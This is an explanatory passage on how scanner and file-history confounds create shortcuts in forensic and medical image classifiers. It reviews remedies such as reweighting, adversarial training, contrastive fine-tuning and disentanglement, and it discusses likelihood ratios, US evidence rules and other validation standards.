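The laboratory should also record the device, software version, operator and session for every image. Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, studied a public collection of mouse skull scans that records each animal's study and strain but not the scanner, session or batch, so nobody can now adjust for those three. They recommend that curators publish a table showing how many examples of each label came from each source.

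Capturing the same object on several devices is better still. *Cross-Sensor Fingerprint Matching Using Siamese Network and Adversarial Learning* (Alrashidi, Alotaibi et al., 2021) uses two such collections. FingerPass contains prints from 720 fingers, each captured 12 times on each of nine sensors, and MOLF contains prints from 1,000 fingers captured on three sensors.

With old material, a laboratory can separate only some of the effects of capture from the evidence. For example, it can scan an inked card on a second scanner to separate the scanner's effect from the card's, but it can't separate the effect of the person's fingers from those of the ink, the paper or the officer who took the prints.

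### Why reweighting needs exceptions

If device and label are already linked in a collection, a developer can give more weight to the examples that break the link. In the two-scanner example, 800 prints follow the pattern and 200 break it. Weighting each of the 800 by 0.625 and each of the 200 by 2.5 makes each of the four combinations of scanner and label count as 250 prints. The weighted φ is then 0, and the rule that uses only the scanner scores 50%.

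Weighting reduces the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 640, so the weighted prints are about as informative as 640 equally weighted ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 prints broke the pattern, five in each class, each exception would need a weight of 50. The effective sample size would then be about 40, and a network could simply memorise the 10 exceptions.

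If every A print came from scanner 1 and every B print from scanner 2, there would be no exceptions to weight, and φ would stay at 1 whatever weights the developer chose. A rule based on the scanner would fit the training labels as well as a perfect rule based on the ridges, since both would be right on every training print.

Schuler and Schuler used the mouse collection to train a network to identify which of 16 genes or genetic elements had been altered in a mutant mouse. Each of the 16 labels came from only one study. The network was right for 84.8% of test mice, while a simple classifier given only background records, such as study and strain, was right for 72.0%. In 18 of its 20 errors, the network confused labels from the same study and strain. These errors looked biologically sensible because research groups tend to study related genes together.

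A second network separated mutants from normal mice with 87.2% accuracy, no better than a rule based only on which study each mouse came from. The network misclassified 4% of normal mice as mutants in studies without mutants, but 68% in studies that also had mutants. Reweighting could help with this task, because some studies included both mutant and normal mice. For the gene labels, Schuler and Schuler conclude that changing the model alone cannot solve the problem.

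### Making the images more alike

Processing can remove some differences between devices. Grommelt and colleagues found that giving real and generated pictures the same compression made detectors considerably more accurate on new generators. But when Bender and colleagues corrected five known differences between their photoacoustic devices, a network could still identify the device perfectly.

Shrinking images may remove the evidence before it removes the traces of how they were captured. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, reduced brain scans from six sites to 12 × 12 × 12 points and trained a simple classifier on the raw values. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.95 for predicting the site but only 0.33 for predicting the person's sex. The scans had received little preparation, so head position or overall brightness might have revealed the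 site, and stricter preparation could lower that score.

Augmentation can help if it disturbs the trace that goes with the label. In experiments by Stojnić and colleagues, blurring and colour changes reduced sensitivity to camera traces. Rotating or flipping a fingerprint, however, leaves most scanner noise intact.

### Training a network to hide the device

Stojnić and colleagues used adversarial training to repair finished encoders, but it can also be used while a network learns its main task. The adversary is the part trained to identify the device from the network's features.

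An early fingerprint example is a system for matching phone photographs of fingers with prints from contact scanners, described by Grosz, Engelsma and colleagues (2021), in *C2CL*. Part of the system is a network that turns each image into a list of features. Its training minimises

loss = identity loss + 0.1 × L

L = −(log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log q_C)/C

where C is the number of capture devices and each q is the probability that the adversary gives to one device. With two devices and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, L is about 1.20. At 0.5 each, it reaches its minimum of about 0.69, because the adversary can do no better than guess.

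The researchers tested the network on 824 fingers from a collection they had kept out of training. An existing network had an equal error rate of 4.07%. Further training on a mixture of phone photographs and contact prints lowered it to 2.68%, longer feature lists and augmentation lowered it to 2.35%, and adding the adversary lowered it to 2.08%. The adversary helped, but much less than the more varied training data. The task also suited adversarial training, because the same fingers appeared in both phone photographs and contact prints.

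Alrashidi and colleagues also used an adversary, with gradient reversal, which calculates how the features should change to help the adversary and then changes them in the opposite direction. Error rates on FingerPass were 1.0–5.2% when both prints came from the same sensor and 2.9–11.4% when they came from different sensors. On MOLF, they were 1.8–3.5% and 10.2–10.7%. The paper gives no results without the adversary, so the adversary's effect is unknown. The training and test sets also contained different impressions of the same fingers, so the results don't measure performance on new people.

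### Training on the same tissue from several scanners

Contrastive training uses paired captures directly. It teaches a network to produce similar features for images of the same object taken on different devices, and different features for images of different objects.

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, applied this to slides of lung cancer. Their method, ScanGen, adds a small network after an unchanged foundation model and trains it with the loss

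L = (1 − α) × d₁² + α × max(0, r − d₂)²

where d₁ is the distance between the features of one specimen on two scanners, and d₂ is the distance between two specimens on the same scanner. The developer chooses α, which balances the two parts, and r, the distance beyond which different specimens need not move farther apart. If α is 0.2, r is 1, d₁ is 0.3 and d₂ is 0.6, the loss is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.104. Moving the two scans of one specimen closer together lowers it, and so does moving the two specimens apart.

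The researchers scanned 323 specimens on each of six scanners. They used 54 specimens to train ScanGen, 45 to tune it and 224 to test it. The task was to predict whether a tumour had a mutation in EGFR, a gene that affects treatment. The labels used to learn this task came from 1,144 other slides. Disagreement in the table is the standard deviation of a specimen's scores across scanners, divided by the absolute value of their mean.

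| Foundation model | Disagreement, without → with ScanGen | AUC for the mutation, without → with ScanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.389 → 0.121 | 0.738 → 0.768 |
| UNI | 0.401 → 0.318 | 0.733 → 0.744 |
| Virchow | 0.443 → 0.206 | 0.744 → 0.758 |
| Gigapath | 0.450 → 0.414 | 0.736 → 0.770 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.324 → 0.215 | 0.821 → 0.835 |

Disagreement fell for every model, by between 8% and 69%, and the AUC rose slightly. The measure of disagreement is somewhat unstable because it can be very large for a specimen whose average score is near zero. Training on three scanners instead of six still reduced disagreement by 27%. The least useful combinations of scanners tended to include two similar Leica scanners.

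*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes SPECTRA, a method from November 2026 that adjusts the foundation model itself. The training images cover 46 tissue types, prepared with 13 staining procedures and imaged on seven scanners. Given a patch of tissue from one combination of scanner and stain, the model has to find the same location among 900 patches from another combination. All 900 share a scanner and a stain, so recognising either doesn't help the model pick the right one.

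The researchers trained on five scanners and ten stains, then tested seven foundation models on the other scanners and stains. The task was to find the matching patch among 256.

| Change between the two images | Matches found before SPECTRA | Matches found after SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 75–98% | Over 99% |
| Stain | 56–83% | 88–93% |

The test used tissue locations that had also appeared in training, so it measures performance on new scanners and stains but not on new tissue. Results on 38 separate cancer classification tasks are better evidence of usefulness. Average AUC on those tasks rose for all seven models, by 0.009 to 0.038, but the classifiers' predicted probabilities became less accurate for four of them.

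### Separating the label from the confounder

Müller and Berens compared several remedies in three experiments, on retinal scans, chest X-rays and handwritten digits. In the digit experiment, a network had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the confounder was the thickness of the lines. Label and confounder agreed in 95% of training images in all three experiments.

Most of the remedies were forms of feature disentanglement. The network divides its features into two parts, z₁ for the label and z₂ for the confounder, and training minimises

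loss = prediction errors + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other and λ sets how much that counts. One choice of D is distance correlation, which checks whether images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂. Another, called MINE, trains an extra network to estimate how much information the two parts share. The researchers also tested adversarial training and rebalancing, which repeats the rare combinations of label and confounder until all combinations are equally common. The table gives the AUC on test sets in which the link was reversed.

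| Remedy | Digits (line thickness) | Fluid around lungs (sex) | Drusen (noise filter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial training and rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| MINE | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

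Distance correlation with rebalancing was the best method overall, and MINE came close. Neither lowered accuracy much on the standard test sets, and for fluid around the lungs, both raised the AUC on the standard test set from 0.79 to 0.88. The main drawback was training time, especially for MINE, which took 76 minutes on the retinal scans, compared with 10 for distance correlation with rebalancing and 5 for ordinary training. All of these methods also require a record of the confounder for the training images.

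Rebalancing alone did nearly as well on the X-rays, but it left more of the confounder in the features. On the retinal scans, a simple classifier could detect the noise filter from z₁ with 80% accuracy after rebalancing alone, compared with 55% when the researchers added distance correlation and 50% for guessing.

### Learning from a small clean set

When the link is complete, a developer can add a small set of images without it. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained a "teacher" network on the clean 20% of their images and a "student" network on the rest, which contained a planted shortcut. The student learned from the labels and also had to match the teacher's predictions at several depths in the network. Matching only the final predictions worked much less well.

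The researchers used chest X-rays with and without a collapsed lung, and photographs of skin lesions. They marked the images with faint noise, a small square in a fixed place, or a square in a random place, and varied how often the mark agreed with the label, from 75% to 100%. The table gives results for the X-rays at 100% agreement. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the share of sick patients detected with the mark and the share detected without it.

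| Training | Gap, noise | Gap, fixed square | Gap, random square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 13.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Marked images, no remedy | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| Marked images, rotation and flipping | 95.7 | 97.9 | 98.4 |
| Marked images, CutMix | 99.3 | 50.3 | 12.6 |
| Marked images, with teacher | 37.7 | 7.9 | 3.5 |

CutMix replaces part of each training image with a piece of another. It can break up a local mark but did almost nothing against noise, which covers the whole image. Of the three shortcuts, noise is the most similar to a scanner trace, and on the X-rays it was also the hardest for the teacher method to remove.

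The student trained on noisy images lost little accuracy. On X-rays without marks, its AUC was 0.741, compared with 0.754 for a network trained only on clean images. For skin lesions, the AUCs were 0.767 and 0.811. The paper doesn't give the teacher's scores, so it is unclear how much the student gained from the larger, marked set.

The method needs a clean set of images to train the teacher. When just 5% of the teacher's images of sick patients contained noise, the student's results became noticeably worse. But a teacher trained on only 56 clean skin images still reduced the bias substantially.

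### When removing the device removes the evidence

Suppose some feature of a fingerprint averages 10 for class A on scanner 1 and 0 for class B on scanner 2. The difference of 10 might come from the ridges, the scanner or both. If the laboratory also has class B prints from scanner 1, averaging 6, and class A prints from scanner 2, averaging 4, it can work out that the ridges contribute 4 and the scanner 6. Without those two groups, any division of the 10 fits the data equally well, and a method that removes the whole difference between scanners also removes all the evidence.

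A weaker link causes a milder form of this problem. At a φ of 0.6, a network that identified the class perfectly from the ridges would still reveal the right scanner 80% of the time. An adversary would penalise the network for that, and the network could reduce the penalty by discarding information about the ridges. Rebalancing removes this conflict, because the class no longer predicts the scanner. That may be why rebalancing raised the AUC for distance correlation from 0.49 to 0.85 on the chest X-rays.

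SPECTRA's results include a possible case of lost evidence. The researchers tested seven models in three ways on a set of tissue images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, and accuracy fell in 20 of the 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points in those 20. Each tissue source code in that archive stands for one type of cancer from one institution, so the code perfectly predicts the disease. The models may have lost either a shortcut that had inflated their earlier scores or real signs of cancer. The researchers say their experiments can't distinguish these explanations.

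Removal can also damage a finished model. Rahbar removed the components of a brain-scan model's features that best predicted the site. This did not harm the model's ability to label whole scans, but it made its outlines of brain structures much less accurate. Their overlap with the reference outlines, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.84 to 0.18, while removing the same number of random components left it at 0.83. The part of the model that draws the outlines had learned from unaltered features, so unfamiliar input may explain some of the drop.

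Paired captures can partly remove the dependence because they provide information that the labelled data lack. ScanGen learned how scanners affect an image from specimens separate from the slides used to learn the mutation. A forensic laboratory whose archive links each class to one scanner could likewise capture a new set of fingers on both scanners and use the pairs to estimate the scanners' effect. This would not correct for other differences between the sources, such as operators or skin condition.

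### Planted and natural shortcuts

Researchers often test remedies on shortcuts they added themselves, which may be easier to remove than natural ones. A planted square or filter is simple, and the researchers know exactly which images contain it. A real scanner can affect noise, sharpness, contrast and cropping at once.

Boland and colleagues tested only planted shortcuts, including a subtle one in artificial brain scans, where small changes in shape matched the label 65% of the time. The teacher reduced the resulting bias but did not eliminate it. The researchers call tests on a wider range of real shortcuts a critical next step.

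Müller and Berens included one natural confounder, the patient's sex, but they selected images to strengthen its link with disease. Adversarial training raised the AUC on the reversed test set to 0.93 for the planted noise filter but only 0.64 for sex. This fits the idea that natural shortcuts are harder to remove, but the two tasks also differed in difficulty, and MINE recovered most of the loss in both. Müller and Berens treated only one known confounder at a time, and they warn that a network may switch to another shortcut once a developer removes the first.

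The fingerprint and tissue-slide studies used real devices, but they mainly measured whether results stayed consistent or accurate across devices. None varied the link between device and label to test whether the remedy stopped a network from using it. A fair comparison would use one task and two real scanners. One training set would link the label to the scanner, another would link it to an added noise pattern with the same φ, and the same remedy would be applied to both.

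## What should a laboratory or court ask before relying on such a classifier?

Developers usually report a classifier's accuracy as an average over thousands of test images. A court has to decide about one comparison, and the developer may never have tested the classifier on a mark from the same surface, captured with the same device, in a file that was copied, cropped and compressed in the same way.

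Suppose a police officer uses a phone to photograph a fingermark on a plastic bag, then sends the picture through a messaging app that compresses it. A laboratory compares the mark with a suspect's print, using software that was right in 99% of 10,000 test comparisons. If 100 of those tests involved phone pictures of marks on plastic, the software could have got all 100 wrong and still scored 99%. If none of the 10,000 tests involved such pictures, the 99% is no direct evidence of how accurate the software is on them.

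Asking for the results of those 100 tests helps, but even if the software got all of them right, its true error rate on such pictures could be as high as about 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit). With 30 tests, the limit would be nearly 10%. A developer also can't test every combination of conditions in advance. Ten devices, ten surfaces and ten file histories make 1,000 combinations, so 100 tests of each would take 100,000 comparisons. It is more practical for the laboratory to reproduce the conditions of a case once it knows them.

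The standard can be lower for a tool that only generates leads, because investigators can check a lead by other means. Guo and colleagues propose using cross-finger matching this way.

### How a shared scanner can inflate a likelihood ratio

Many forensic scientists express the strength of a comparison as a likelihood ratio (LR):

LR = probability of the evidence if the two items share a source / probability of the evidence if they do not

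A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither explanation. A ratio of 25 means it is 25 times as probable if the items share a source. That doesn't make it 25 to 1 that the suspect left the mark, because the answer also depends on the other evidence in the case:

odds after the comparison = odds before the comparison × LR

The scientist supplies the ratio, and the court judges the rest.

With a classifier, the evidence is usually a similarity score, and the laboratory estimates both probabilities from test pairs whose true source it knows. A scanner can distort the result, as an invented example shows. The example counts scores only as high or low to keep the arithmetic short.

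| Pairs in the validation set | Number | High scores |
|---|---|---|
| One person, same scanner | 1,000 | 900 (90%) |
| Two people, same scanner | 100 | 18 (18%) |
| Two people, different scanners | 900 | 18 (2%) |

Of the 1,000 pairs from two people, 36 (3.6%) have high scores, so the laboratory reports a likelihood ratio of 90/3.6 = 25 for a high score.

In the case itself, the same scanner captured both prints, so the relevant comparison is with the second row of the table, which gives a ratio of 90/18 = 5. The laboratory's ratio of 25 overstates the evidence by a factor of five, because only a tenth of its pairs of prints from different people shared a scanner. If the other evidence puts the odds that the suspect left the mark at 1 to 100, a ratio of 25 raises the probability to 20%, while a ratio of 5 raises it to about 5%.

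If the prints had come from different scanners, the laboratory could not calculate the ratio. The validation set contains no pairs of prints from the same person captured on different scanners, so nobody knows how often such pairs get high scores.

A likelihood ratio is well calibrated if results reported as, say, 25 occur 25 times as often among same-source pairs as among different-source pairs. The 25 in the example is perfectly calibrated for the validation set, and checking it on more pairs with the same mix of scanners would confirm it, just as an ordinary random split confirms the accuracy of a model that relies on a shortcut. To get the right figure for the case, the laboratory has to calculate the ratio from pairs captured the same way as the prints in the case.

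### The dispute over attributing a trace to its source

A sharp exchange in 2022 concerned whether machine learning should have any part in such conclusions. It began with Alex Biedermann's *The strange persistence of (source) “identification” claims in forensic literature* (2022). Biedermann, a forensic scientist at the University of Lausanne, objects to experts declaring that a trace came from one particular person or object. Most of his paper concerns human examiners, but one part criticises "machinism", his name for giving the task to a machine that learns from examples.

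Biedermann criticizes a common design in which a developer trains a model on pairs labelled "same source" or "different source", and the model then assigns one of these labels to the pair in a real case. He argues that such a label is too strong. When the pool of possible sources is open, attributing a mark to one finger means ruling out every other finger, and nobody has examined them all. Even an imperfect attribution would be a decision, and legal procedure does not leave that decision to experts.

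He also argues that such a decision requires the other evidence in the case and a judgement about how much worse a false identification is than a missed one, neither of which training data can supply. A random forest decides by a majority vote of its trees, so 51 votes out of 100 would be enough for "same source", however weak the other evidence and however serious a mistake would be.

Biedermann anticipates that developers might change the output from a label to a measure of evidential strength. He thinks they would then only be doing what conventional statistical methods already do when they produce likelihood ratios. He also thinks programming preferences into the model wouldn't help, because decision theory can combine people's beliefs and preferences but can't determine what those should be. He accepts machine learning for sorting tasks, such as finding illegal images in a large collection,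 though he notes that people may want to check the labels themselves.

Morrison, Ramos and colleagues (2022), in *A strawman with machine learning for a brain*, agreed "wholeheartedly" with his criticism of identification claims but rejected his treatment of machine learning. They said he had defined "standard" machine learning as producing categorical decisions and then criticised it for doing so. They acknowledged that some researchers misuse it this way, but feared readers would think this was its only or main use. They pointed to a growing literature on using machine learning to calculate well-calibrated likelihood ratios from relevant data, and on validating such systems under casework conditions. Their examples include voices, gunshot residue, glass and traces of petrol in fire debris.

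In his reply, *Machine learning enthusiasts should stick to the facts*, Biedermann (2022) denied that this was a strawman, since Morrison and colleagues had agreed that the misuse was real. He said he had criticised one well-defined design, not machine learning as a whole. His earlier paper had mentioned likelihood ratios several times and had not criticised using machine learning to calculate them.

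The two sides largely agree, since neither wants software to declare a source. Biedermann's original text mostly supports his reply, because he noted there that some techniques might escape his criticism. But he also wrote that the criticism applied to deep learning "even to a larger extent". The objection by Morrison and colleagues has some force on that point, because a neural network's score can be used to calculate a likelihood ratio as easily as to assign a label.

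Neither side discussed capture devices. Reporting a likelihood ratio instead of a label doesn't remove a shortcut, as the inflated ratio of 25 shows. Testing with what Morrison and colleagues call relevant data and casework conditions protects better, provided the laboratory counts the scanner and the file's history among those conditions.

### What US federal courts require

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the court, is based on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. The last requirement matters most here, because a method that is reliable on average may not be reliable for the images in dispute.

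*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) confirms that Rule 702 covers AI when a testifying expert uses it to reach a conclusion. The committee, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. The rule does not clearly apply when nobody testifies as an expert, for example when a witness who merely "pressed the button" presents the result of a face-recognition search. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

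The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The first version, Law360 reported, applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, and exempted the output of "basic scientific instruments". The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. They disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admissible without an expert to explain it.

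In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

Neither the redrafted rule nor its explanatory note mentions scanners, cameras or compression. The note does give judges a list of things to consider, including:

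- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand"
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system

The second item could easily cover a capture device, but a lawyer would have to argue that it does. The first is less helpful because "population" suggests people, and a training set can represent every group of people well even when nearly all the images in one class come from one scanner.

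Another passage in the note could allow evidence from a classifier that relies on a shortcut. If nobody can explain how a system reached its answer, the note would allow an expert to describe its training and show a low error rate, for example through validation studies. Such studies are convincing only if their test images have no link between capture device and label.

Rule 707 is not in force. The committee decided in May not to release the redraft for comment, and the redraft would need a new comment period before it could go forward. Bellin's abstract, posted that month, treats the original proposal as dead. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes a symposium planned for October 2026 to consider whether the rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward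 mothballing" the wider project on AI rules. For now, a party challenging a classifier is in the strongest position when an expert relies on it, because Rule 702 then clearly applies.

### File history in the draft rule on deepfakes

A separate draft, Rule 901(c), comes closer to mentioning capture conditions. It covers claims that generative AI fabricated an item of evidence. The challenger would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to prove that it is more likely than not authentic.

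The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested a list of facts that could support such a challenge. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), the list includes missing metadata, unexplained compression artefacts and the absence of the original file. These are facts about a file's history, but the list is meant for judging the item itself and doesn't require anyone to test whether a detector relies on them.

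Many of these signs have innocent causes. A messaging app may strip the metadata from a genuine photograph and compress it again. If the party challenging the photograph also submits a high score from a forgery detector that reacts to compression, the court may count the compression and the score as two signs of fabrication, even though the score only reflects the compression.

The draft is still unapproved, and there is little sign yet that such disputes are common. In a January 2026 survey of federal judges, 15 of 931 respondents said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, though the survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned.

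### PCAST, ISO, the UK code and the EU AI Act

The idea of validating a method under the conditions of the case predates these drafts. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) published a report on forensic methods that compare features such as fingerprints. The council distinguished foundational validity, which requires studies showing that a method is repeatable and accurate, from validity as applied, which requires that the examiner used the method reliably in the case. It also expected experts to show that the samples in the studies were relevant to the facts of the case.

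In its report, PCAST assessed software for analysing mixed DNA and considered the evidence adequate only for mixtures of up to three people in which the minor contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. A laboratory could state the limits of a fingerprint classifier just as specifically, by listing the scanners, surfaces and compression settings it has tested. PCAST's recommendations were not binding, however, and the US Department of Justice declined to adopt them.

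ISO 21043 is an international standard for forensic science, with parts on vocabulary, the collection and storage of items, analysis, interpretation and reporting. ISO published the last three parts in 2025. The standard allows likelihood ratios, but it covers every branch of forensic science, so each field has to work out which conditions matter. A laboratory has to follow the standard only where a law, a contract or an accreditation body requires it.

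In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's code of practice has had statutory force since October 2023. The code requires laboratories to show that a method is fit for its intended purpose, using test material that represents real casework. Breaking the code doesn't automatically make evidence inadmissible, but a court may take the breach into account.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if law enforcement authorities use them to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations and prosecutions. Developers of high-risk systems must use relevant and sufficiently representative data that reflect the setting where the system will operate. They must also document where the data came from and warn users about foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy. An unfamiliar scanner seems to be such a circumstance, although the Act does not name it.

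It is less clear which forensic classifiers the category includes. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, listed police systems for detecting deepfakes separately, but the final Act dropped that entry. A detector that police use to decide whether a video is genuine still seems to evaluate the reliability of evidence, though a supplier could argue otherwise. The duties for such systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so anyone relying on them needs to check the dates in the current text.

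The general validation requirements in these four texts do not appear to specifically mention the capture device or compression history. They justify demanding tests under realistic conditions, but someone still has to realise that the scanner is one of those conditions.

### Disclosures to request

A court or laboratory can ask for four specific things. The developer has to supply the first three. The laboratory can do the fourth itself if it can run the software on new images, even when the software is a commercial product whose internals are secret.

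1. Ask for the number of training and test images for each combination of label and device, and also by session, office and file format if the developer recorded them. For software that compares two items, ask how many same-source and different-source pairs shared a device or session. Equal totals for each device are not enough.

2. Ask for results on devices that contributed nothing to training, with the number of cases and the errors for each class on each device. The developer should also state the threshold and whether anyone adjusted it for the new device.

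3. Ask for an artefact-only baseline on the same test, using the border, the compression, the length of a silence or any other suspected artefact, and compare it with the classifier's own score.

4. Ask for a recapture test that matches the case. The laboratory needs the original file and a record of every later step, including any messaging app, cropping or enlargement. It should then put marks from known people on the same kind of surface, capture them with the same model of device (or the same unit, if it is available), process them in the same way, and run both same-source and different-source comparisons. Capturing some of the marks on a second device as well would show how much the score depends on the first. The size of the test limits the likelihood ratio it can support. If 90% of same-source pairs get a high score and none of 300 independent different-source pairs do, the true rate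 for different sources could still be about 1%, so the test supports a ratio of roughly 90 and cannot justify one in the millions.
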